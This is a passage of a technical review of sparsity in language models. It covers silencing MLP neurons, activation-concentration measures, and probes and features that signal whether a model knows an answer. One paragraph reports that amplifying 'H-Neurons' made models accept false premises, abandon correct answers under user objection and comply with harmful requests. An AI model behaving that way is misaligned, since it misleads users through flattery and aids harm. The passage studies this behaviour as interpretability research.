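Silencing also lowers accuracy on questions with one-letter answers, a loss that accumulating errors cannot explain. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) silenced 70% of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing them based on the context. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.6% on HellaSwag, which tests everyday plausibility, and from 66.6% to 34.1% on a multiple-choice version of MMLU. Guessing scores 25% on both, so the model kept 73% of its margin over guessing on HellaSwag but only 22% on MMLU. The MMLU accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3 14B, fell from 82.2% to 52.3%. The MMLU losses in Shrestha and colleagues' tests showed that attention heads matter for such questions too.

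Tyagi and colleagues also asked a model to write about electric cars and then about Italian food. After the 100th token, they silenced half of its neurons, chosen based on the text about cars, and kept the same ones silenced. The model finished the part about cars fluently, but for Italian food it wrote headings about Italian cuisine and regional cooking styles with nothing under them. Restoring all the neurons at token 400 produced a normal paragraph about Italian food, so the knowledge was still in the weights. Restoring them at token 500 did not help, possibly because the model was by then continuing its own repeated headings.

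This is a single example, but a test on 500 prompts is consistent with it. DART compares recent attention outputs with those from when it chose the neurons, and chooses again if they have diverged. Reselection raised the similarity of the sparse model's text to the full model's from 0.27 to 0.38 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. In summaries of long documents, about 100 reselections per 100,000 tokens were enough.

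Silencing does much less damage on questions about a given passage, because the prompt contains the facts and attention can retrieve them. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports a similar difference in a model with a separate memory module. With the module switched off, the model kept 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but 93% of its score on a reading-comprehension test. The module is not an ordinary MLP block, so this result only suggests that silencing MLP neurons would have a similar effect.

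Math accuracy can fall faster than factual recall. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), static pruning of 70% of Qwen3 8B's weights lowered GSM8K accuracy from 87.6% to 28.1%, while factual recall declined more gradually. The effect on truthfulness varies between models. Zhou and colleagues report that the per-token rule raised Llama 3 8B's TruthfulQA score from 49.5% to 52.0% but lowered the 70B model's from 51.2% to 48.4%.

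### What "largely unchanged" covers

Claims of little or no loss at 50% sparsity depend on the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, based their claim for R-Sparse on common-sense reasoning, language modelling and summarisation. The RoShift experiments cover a wider range of tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3 8B when it skips 50% or 60% of the computation in its weight matrices.

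| Task | Full | TEAL, 50% | RoShift, 50% | TEAL, 60% | RoShift, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 76.9 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 57.4 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 69.8 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 61.8 | 64.2 |

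PIQA scores hardly change, while MATH-500 scores fall by at least five points at 50% sparsity with either method. Conditions were also gentler for the mathematics and programming tests, because the model processed their prompts in full and skipped computation only while generating its answers.

RoShift does better partly because it treats a skipped neuron as if its gate had its median value instead of zero. It subtracts each neuron's median gate value, skips neurons whose remaining value is small, and adds back the effect of the medians with one precomputed matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B at 50% sparsity, this change alone raised the average score of a simple selection rule from 52.4% to 58.6%, compared with 63.9% for the full model. The complete method needs about 29% more memory at its peak.

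Which selection rule does better also depends on whether sparsity is measured by neurons silenced or weights read. When both rules silence the same number of neurons, choosing them at each token usually harms mathematics less than choosing them once per prompt. But CATS, which chooses at each token, must first read all the gate weights. To read roughly as few weights as the per-prompt rule does when it silences 50% of neurons, CATS has to silence about 70%. At those settings in Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored 2.7% on GSM8K with CATS and 36.4% with the per-prompt rule. The 70B model's scores were close, at 73.9% and 76.5%.

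Silencing about half of the neurons in models with gated MLPs, without retraining, leaves the output largely unchanged for short answers, common-sense choices and questions about a supplied text. In mathematics and programming, this is true only for some models, when neurons are selected accurately at each token, and usually with a loss of several points. It is not true when the set of neurons is fixed and the model has to calculate, write code or change the subject.

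## How activity might reveal what a model knows, 2022 to 2025

A language model asked about an obscure person may recall a fact or make one up, and the two answers can read equally well. Researchers have therefore looked for a difference in the model's internal activity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) describes the intuition that recall should strongly activate a few specialised units, while guessing should spread activity widely. The comparison comes from physics, where a wave in a disordered material can stay in a small region or extend through the whole material. If the intuition is right, a number computed before the model writes its first word could indicate that the answer will be a guess.

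### From sparsity to concentration

Because of contextual sparsity, concentrated activity on a single question doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. If a model can lose most of its heads and neurons at almost any token with little change in output, its activity is concentrated in a minority of units both when it guesses and when it recalls. Only a difference between questions in how concentrated the activity is could help distinguish the two.

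Brzezinka makes this argument too, but overstates the evidence for it. Brzezinka writes that most heads and MLP parameters can be silenced "regardless of whether the model knows the answer", and cites the *Deja Vu* and *Lazy Neuron* papers. Neither study sorted its inputs by what the model knew. Suppose a model uses 15% of its neurons on the 20% of questions where it guesses, and 2.5% on the rest. The average is 5%, the same as if it used 5% on every question.

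Even in that case, the model would leave 85% of its neurons unused when guessing, so the claim may well be true. Li and colleagues found that image models stay sparse when trained on random labels, which also suggests this, though their finding concerns how a network was trained rather than what a trained model knows.

### Measuring concentration

Measures of activity concentration start from the share of energy (squared size) in each entry of a vector. For the activations a₁, a₂, … of the neurons in one MLP block at one token, the share of neuron i is

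pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Brzezinka uses two measures of how unevenly these shares are distributed. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

If n neurons have equal shares, each share is 1/n and the IPR is n × 1/n² = 1/n. Its reciprocal, 1/IPR, is therefore the effective number of active neurons. Spectral entropy is

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With n equal shares, S is log n, so e^S gives another effective number. A high IPR or a low entropy means concentrated activity.

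Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, apply similar measures to the residual stream after the last layer. Their main measure is Top-k Energy, the total share held by the largest k% of entries. They also use effective rank, which they define as e^S divided by the number of entries, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) originally defined effective rank for a matrix, as the exponential of the entropy of its singular values after scaling them to add up to one. Szatkowski and colleagues used it in this sense for sets of activation vectors. A single vector treated as a matrix has only one singular value, so its effective rank in the original sense is always 1. The term "spectral entropy" also comes from this matrix setting, and there is no spectrum when researchers apply it to one vector.

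An example shows how concentration differs from sparsity. Take a block of 10,000 neurons, of which 500 are active and the rest are exactly zero. In one case, the 500 have equal shares of the energy. In the other, ten neurons hold half of the energy and the remaining 490 share the other half equally. The IPR in the uneven case is

10 × 0.05² + 490 × (0.5/490)² ≈ 0.0255

| Measure | Equal shares | Half the energy in ten neurons |
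|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 500 | 500 |
| Effective number, 1/IPR | 500 | 39 |
| Spectral entropy S | 6.21 | 4.94 |
| Effective number, e^S | 500 | 140 |
| Effective rank for one vector | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Top-1% Energy | 20% | 59% |
| Top-5% Energy | 100% | 100% |

Both cases have a sparsity of 95%, but the effective number falls from 500 to 39. The ten neurons' activations only have to be seven times as large as the others' to cause this drop, because energy grows with the square of the activation. The two measures of effective number differ in the uneven case because the IPR squares the shares, which gives more weight to the largest ones. Top-5% Energy is the same in both cases, since the largest 5% of entries include all 500 active neurons. This problem is less severe in the residual stream, which has few exact zeros.

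The difference in concentration also barely affects how many neurons the model could skip. To keep 90% of the energy, it would need 450 neurons in the even case and 402 in the uneven one. Two questions could therefore have nearly the same contextual sparsity despite differing greatly in concentration, so evidence about one property is weak evidence about the other.

### What a single number leaves out

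None of these measures depends on which units are active. If four neurons have activations (3, 1, 0, 0) for one question and (1, 3, 0, 0) for another, every measure gives the same value for both. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first neuron's gives 2 for the first question and −2 for the second, which separates them. A model could use entirely different neurons for familiar and unfamiliar names without any change in concentration.

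The measures depend on the choice of coordinates. The vector (1, 0) has an effective number of 1, but after a rotation by 45 degrees it becomes about (0.71, 0.71), with an effective number of 2. Individual MLP neurons are a natural choice of coordinates because the activation function acts on each one separately. There is less reason to use the individual entries of the residual stream. Roy and Vetterli proved that their matrix version, unlike the single-vector version, does not change under rotation. A neuron's contribution depends equally on its activation and its output vector, but concentration computed from activations leaves out the output vector.

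In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few entries of the residual stream thousands of times larger than the median. In Llama 2 13B, the two largest were about 1,264 and 781, compared with a median of 0.4. They appeared only at the first token and always in the same two positions of the vector. If those two entries hold nearly all the energy, the effective number of entries at that token is about 1.7, whatever the text is about.

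These values are nearly constant, but the model needs them. Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Model | Change to the massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
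| Llama 2 13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. The massive activations therefore work like constants built into the model, so a concentration score that they dominate contains almost no information about the question. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same stability in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where the affected vectors keep nearly the same direction across tasks and inputs.

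Massive activations occur at different tokens in different models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, Sun and colleagues also found them at punctuation marks and at words such as "of". Activity could therefore seem more concentrated for a prompt that ends in a comma than for one that ends in a noun, for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

Sun and colleagues studied the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, but the two are connected. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues traced massive activations to one MLP block, which produces them when a single entry of its input is extreme enough. The block's output then reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix. Each column is one neuron's output vector, so a few neurons probably dominate that block's activations as well.

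To limit the effect of such outliers, Brzezinka lowers every activation above the 99th percentile to that level before computing the shares. This can also remove a real difference. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the cut-off affects the 100 largest activations, so if all the activations are positive, it reduces the ten strong ones to the size of the other 490. The effective number is then 500 in both cases.

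Finally, the energy in a unit is a poor guide to the information in it. Silencing a unit shows whether later layers depend on its output. A researcher reading the activations can multiply a tiny but consistent difference by a large weight, even if the model doesn't use that difference. A concentration score, by contrast, barely counts small activations. Researchers have largely not tested whether the units that can be silenced contain readable information about what the model knows.

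### Reading knowledge from directions and units

According to a rival account, it matters which directions or units are active, not how concentrated the activity is overall. The simplest way to look for such a direction is with a linear probe. Researchers record a vector h for many inputs, label each input, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high for one label and low for the other. The training examples determine w, so a probe can use a small difference in any combination of entries of h.

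Probes of this kind have been studied for longer than concentration measures. As Brzezinka recounts, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier in 2023 to predict from hidden activations whether a statement was true. By 2025, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues were predicting the accuracy of answers from the question alone, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues found that information about truthfulness was concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer, and that probes trained on one dataset could fail on another.

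Brzezinka's own probe had to distinguish 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones in each of four Polish language models called Bielik. Its input was the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was between 0.99 and 1.00. With only 84 names and at least 1,536 entries in each vector, a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training data, so Brzezinka scored it on names left out of training. Brzezinka also shuffled the labels 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of the best layer. Only 5% of those runs scored above about 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model.

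Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognisable concept. The team asked models from Google's Gemma 2 family about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

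For each feature, they computed

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and the reverse for features of unknown entities. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so it had to work for all of them. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers and responded almost exclusively to one group. The feature for unknown entities was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", for example, and the one for known entities on "Michael Jordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often.

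Telling right answers from wrong ones was harder. Ferrando and colleagues searched a smaller chat model, Gemma 2B, for features that differed between correct and incorrect answers, leaving out questions the model declined to answer. They read the activations just before the answer began. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance but far from reliable. On ordinary web text, it responded to statements that something, such as the cause of a fire, was unknown or undisclosed.

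Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched individual MLP neurons instead. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the length of its contribution relative to the length of the block's whole output, and averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the answer tokens of wrong answers, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons", short for hallucination-associated neurons.

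Fewer than one neuron in a thousand remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, about nine of roughly 459,000 did, or 0.02 per thousand. Gao and colleagues compared these neurons with an equal number chosen at random. The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons |
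|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

The H-Neurons also did better on biomedical questions, at 66 to 76%. The results on questions about invented things are harder to interpret. These questions have no correct factual answer, so the acceptable responses are presumably those in which the model declines or questions the premise. A classifier could do well by recognising that the model is declining. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since its H-Neurons did worse than chance.

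Even the random neurons reached 56 to 68% on the trivia questions, which suggests that weak information about correctness is spread through the MLP blocks. Most randomly chosen neurons probably have little effect on any one output, so this indirectly supports the idea that information can still be read from dispensable units. However, Gao and colleagues did not select neurons for having little effect.

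Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, also report a result that contradicts the intuition that guessing spreads activity. They used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B and measured how far its features were from their average in factual answers. Hallucinated answers moved away from that average mainly in the late layers, and a small number of features accounted for most of the distance. They conclude that a few strong features, rather than diffuse noise, cause hallucinations. But their autoencoder represents each vector with only about 30 of 131,072 features, so a few features will necessarily account for much of any difference. The finding therefore does not show how concentrated activity is among the model's own neurons.

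### Changing the units and watching the answer

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Researchers have therefore changed features and neurons directly and observed what the model does.

Ferrando and colleagues added the direction of a feature to the residual stream at the last token of a name and at the tokens that follow the question. When they added the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than it did without the change. It also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented details about a player who does not exist. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could add the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream greatly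 reduced refusals. Ten randomly chosen features served as controls.

The features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, before Google fine-tuned it to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, which pushed the model far outside its normal range. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

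The features act partly through some attention heads in the later layers. These heads normally copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and they give the name more weight when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature lowered that weight even for known entities, and adding the known-entity feature raised it. The features therefore affect whether the model retrieves facts, as well as whether it declines to answer.

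Researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that produce a can't-answer reply are active by default when a user asks a question, but features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name activated none of these familiarity features, and the reply was an apology for lacking the information. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the familiarity features suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball".

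The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity.

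Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The increase was not steady in every model, and it was steeper on average in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. They conclude that the neurons promote compliance, and that answering without knowing is one form of it. A classifier built on these neurons may therefore detect a readiness to answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

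The H-Neurons appear to predate instruction tuning. Classifiers trained on the tuned models still separated right from wrong answers in the corresponding base models, and tuning had changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. Gao and colleagues caution that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not control hallucinations effectively.

A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising the name had apparently led the model to answer even though it could not supply a correct title.

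## Two tests of activity concentration as a sign of familiarity, 2026

Two 2026 studies tested whether the concentration of a model's activity depends on what the model has learned, and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. Jin and colleagues, in work accepted at NeurIPS, conclude that a model's final vector becomes more concentrated when a question is harder or less familiar. Brzezinka found that similar measures separate famous names from unfamiliar ones, but interprets the difference as activity being more spread out for unfamiliar names. The studies measured different vectors on different kinds of questions, so they could both be right.

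### Harder questions and the last hidden state

Jin and colleagues studied the last hidden state (the residual stream after the last layer) at the last token of the prompt. The model converts this vector directly into scores for the first token of its answer. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They asked for answers without written reasoning because the effect was less stable when the models reasoned step by step. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is higher when the state is more concentrated.

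They varied difficulty in four ways.

| Source of difficulty | Comparison | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Five levels in MATH-500; scores from about 1 to 10 in DeepMath-103K | Rises with difficulty |
| Answer options | 10, 15 or 20 options for the same question | Rises at each step in nearly all of 14 subjects |
| Conflicting information | A true statement or an altered one | Top-10% Energy higher by about 0.05 for the altered one |
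| Context length | 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background | Rises in the last layers, hardly changes in the middle ones |

In MATH-500, the correlation between difficulty and concentration was above 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B on all three measures they plotted. This figure appears to describe the averages for the five levels rather than the 500 individual problems. Averaging removes most of the variation between problems and can turn a weak relationship into a strong one. Suppose the correlation across individual problems is 0.2, so that difficulty explains 4% of the variation in concentration. Averaging over 100 problems per level divides the other 96% by 100, leaving 0.96%. The correlation between the averages is then

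√(4 / (4 + 0.96)) ≈ 0.90

With only five points, a correlation of 0.89 is also barely significant, with a p-value of about 0.04.

Difficulty correlated only weakly with Top-10% Energy across individual problems in DeepMath-103K, with coefficients of 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 problems, but a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value with that many problems.

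These correlations convert to AUROC, the measure Brzezinka uses. If difficulty and concentration both followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen problem from the harder half of the set would have a more concentrated state than one from the easier half 62% of the time in the 1.5B model and 56% of the time in the 3B model. Guessing would give 50%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual inputs.

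### Length, answers and confidence

Extra options and background text make a prompt longer as well as harder, and harder mathematics problems may also be longer. Jin and colleagues do not report results with prompt length held constant.

Prompt length cannot explain all the differences in concentration, however. In another test, Qwen2.5-1.5B received a question about the colour of a mango, preceded by different texts. Top-10% Energy was 67% after a sentence about bananas, 69% after a false sentence about bananas and 82% after the single unrelated word "Promotion", so the shortest prompt gave the most concentrated state. This supports the idea that strange inputs concentrate the last hidden state, although a lone word at the start of a prompt is unusual in form as well as content.

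The test with conflicting information avoids much of the length problem, because the altered statements differ from the true ones by only a word or two. For example, one altered statement says that an equation shows the equality of "9" expressions instead of two. But under the prompt listed for this test, the model must judge whether a statement is correct and reply "True" or "False", so the correct reply differs between the two groups. Since the last hidden state determines the reply, the groups could differ in concentration because the model is about to produce different words.

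A related problem is that Jin and colleagues did not compare easy and hard questions on which the model was equally confident. Models tend to be less certain about harder questions, and a model's next-token probabilities are computed from the last hidden state. Their measure may therefore add little to what the output probabilities already show.

They also used the measure to choose worked examples for a prompt, in a method called Sparsity-Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning. It sorts the available examples into groups by Top-k Energy, finds those most similar in meaning to the new question, and picks from the group whose energy matches the question's. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for Auto-CoT, an existing method that picks examples by clustering. The difference is seven problems out of 500, and each score has a sampling error of about two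 percentage points. They name no baseline that chooses examples by similarity alone, so the gain may not come from concentration at all.

### Does training make familiar inputs less concentrated?

The evidence linking difficulty to familiarity comes mainly from models that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch. They trained the models on artificial facts, each made up of two entities and a relation between them. Rules connected the facts. For example, if x has relation 1 to y, and y has relation 2 to z, then x has relation 3 to z. The test sets contained facts from training, new facts that follow from rules with at least three steps, and new facts that follow from rules with one or two. The table shows results after 2,500 training steps.

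| Model | Measure | Facts from training | New facts, long rules | New facts, short rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion parameters | Accuracy | 81% | 63% | 38% |
| 1.34 billion parameters | Top-10% Energy | 45.7% | 45.9% | 46.2% |
| 20 million parameters | Accuracy | 64% | 42% | 31% |
| 20 million parameters | Top-10% Energy | 42.1% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

In the largest model, concentration rose as accuracy fell, but only by about half a percentage point in total. The smaller models showed no consistent pattern. Short rules were harder because several answers often fit the same question, so even a model that had learned the rules perfectly would have to divide its probability among them. The new facts with short rules therefore differ in ambiguity as well as familiarity, which raises the confidence problem again.

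Concentration changed much more during training. The largest model's Top-5% Energy rose from 27.5% to about 31.8% after 1,300 steps, then fell to 27.8% by step 5,000, while accuracy remained high. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as the model selecting useful features and the fall as the model spreading what it has learned over more features. In their account, this spreading is never completed for unfamiliar inputs, so the activity they produce stays concentrated.

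A vector of independent, normally distributed random numbers has a Top-5% Energy of about 28%, and the model's states began and ended near that value. Because random noise spreads its energy about this evenly, an even spread is not evidence of well-learned knowledge, although it can accompany it.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. It concerns N, which is approximately the average absolute value of the entries in the last hidden state, over all training examples. In a simplified model of training, N changes at the rate

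dN/dt = −D − C + R

where D comes from the gradient of the loss, C from weight decay (a standard training rule that shrinks weights), and R from everything else. C is approximately λN, where λ is the strength of the decay. If D and R together never exceed a bound B in size, N must fall whenever it is greater than about B/λ. They then prove that N rises during any later period in which certain conditions hold, including that some training examples remain hard for the model.

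This proof does not explain the experiment. N depends on the length of a vector as well as its shape. Halving every entry of (4, 2, 1, 1) halves its average from 2 to 1 but leaves the shares of energy unchanged. The theorem also guarantees a fall in N only with weight decay (λ > 0), and Jin and colleagues trained their models without it. In the proof, the later rise comes from examples that are still hard for the model, whereas the verbal explanation attributes it to examples that the model has learned well.

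### Famous, obscure and invented names

Brzezinka studied familiarity more directly, using names instead of tasks of varying difficulty. Each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish, for a total of 504 prompts for each of the four Bielik models. Each prompt was a question in Polish about who the person was or what the place was, with a request for a one-sentence answer.

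As with the linear probe, the measurements come from the last token of the prompt. Every prompt within a group ends with the same words, so this token is the same for famous and invented names. The names differ only slightly in length, and the number of tokens in an athlete's name separates famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones, which use a different tokenizer.

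Brzezinka computed the inverse participation ratio and the entropy in every layer and reported the best result. Choosing the best of dozens of layers produces high scores even by chance, so Brzezinka repeated the shuffled-label test used for the probe, with 10,000 shuffles. The table gives the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded, which serves as a floor. Brzezinka also chose the layer using half of the names and scored it on the other half. All figures are AUROCs for athletes.

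| Model | Famous or invented | Same, layer chosen on other names | Floor from shuffled labels | Famous or obscure | Obscure or invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.713 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.705 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.709 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

No shuffle reached the observed score for famous and invented names in any model. The other three groups gave similar results, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 1.00.

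The comparison between famous and obscure athletes is the most informative because all the names are real. An invented name could produce unusual activity just because it is an unusual string of letters. The models have probably learned almost nothing about either the obscure or the invented athletes, yet dispersion separates these two groups with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. Some of the difference between famous and invented names may therefore come from the strings themselves, or from slight familiarity with parts of the real names.

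Brzezinka also partly controlled for confidence, measured as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token. This entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.83, so dispersion in the MLP blocks contains information about familiarity that this simple measure misses.

Linear probes trained on one kind of name also worked on others, with average AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model. Most of the weak results involved cities, whose prompts began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka asked "What do you know about" both cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.98. These tests do not show whether a single dispersion threshold would work for all four groups.

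### What the Bielik score measures

The published AUROCs do not show whether unfamiliar names make activity more concentrated or less. Brzezinka reports

max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

where AUC is the ordinary score with a fixed direction. If every invented name produces more dispersed activity than every famous name in one layer, the score is 1.0. It is also 1.0 if every invented name produces less dispersed activity. The direction could even differ between layers or models, and the paper does not report it for individual layers.

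Brzezinka nevertheless interprets dispersed activity as a sign of an unfamiliar name and suggests sending questions with high dispersion to a search system. If familiar names produced the more dispersed activity in the layer a developer chose, the system would look up famous people and let the model answer on its own about obscure ones. A developer could check for this by testing a few labelled names, but the method would then no longer work without labels.

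Brzezinka calls the recorded values "post-SwiGLU" activations, but they are the output of the activation function, which in a SwiGLU block is the gate vector before multiplication by the up-projection. A neuron with a large gate value and an up-projection near zero therefore counts as active even though it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The results show that the pattern of gate values depends on familiarity, but they do not show how many neurons contribute substantially or how many could be silenced.

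The result depends in part on the 99th-percentile cut-off for outliers. Brzezinka tested other cut-offs on the 1.5B model.

| Cut-off | Best AUROC, inverse participation ratio | Best AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| 99th percentile (used in the study) | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.836 | 0.890 |
| None | 0.889 | 0.905 |

The chosen cut-off gave the highest scores for both measures, and the shuffled-label test does not correct for this choice. All scores are still well above the floor of about 0.70, so at every setting at least one layer separates the names.

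Individual layers are much less stable. In layer 22, the best layer for the chosen cut-off, the AUROC for entropy was about 0.94 with that cut-off, 0.51 with a cut-off at the 95th percentile, and 0.73 with no cut-off. The scores don't show the direction of the difference, so the famous names could be more concentrated with one cut-off and less concentrated with another.

### Familiar names and wrong facts

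Familiarity and factual reliability are different properties. A model may have been trained on thousands of mentions of the footballer Robert Lewandowski and still credit him with a world championship he never won. Brzezinka measured both on the same athletes by having each model answer every question five times. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, judged the answers about famous athletes, once strictly and once with rules that tolerated harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit. A model counted as fully correct on an athlete only if all five answers passed.

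| Model | Fully correct, strict judging | Fully correct, lenient judging | AUROC, famous or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.946 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.984 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.957 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.972 |

The smallest model's activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict judging the model gave no fully correct description of any famous athlete. A score that detects familiar names can therefore be high even when the model's answers are unreliable.

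Telling Lewandowski from an invented athlete is so easy that even the smallest model scores close to the maximum, so the results do not show that familiarity stops growing with model size. A test with moderately famous names might reveal an improvement. The 7B model also differs from the others in more than size, because its developers made it by pruning a larger Bielik model and training the result to imitate the larger one.

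Brzezinka then tested whether dispersion separates right from wrong answers among the famous athletes alone. Using thresholds of three, four and five correct answers out of five gave 12 comparisons across the models. Eight of these had at least eight athletes on each side of the threshold. In those eight, the better of the two dispersion measures had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.78.

These scores are probably no better than chance. With half as many names, chance variation is about √2 times as large, so a floor of 0.71 for 84 names corresponds to roughly 0.79 for 42. The floor is higher still when one side has only eight or nine athletes. All eight results fall below it, and two of them came from the first two layers, where the model has done little of its computation. The linear probe varied more widely, from 0.58 to 0.93, and Brzezinka regards its best result as only suggestive.

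Dispersion did not reliably detect wrong answers about famous athletes, but a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The 11B model had 9 wrong and 33 right cases, and with that sample an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.1.

### Semantic entropy

Brzezinka compared dispersion with semantic entropy, an established method that looks for disagreement between several answers to the same question. A second model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. If group c contains n_c of the five answers, then

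semantic entropy = −Σ (n_c/5) log(n_c/5)

Five answers with the same meaning give 0, a split of three and two gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61.

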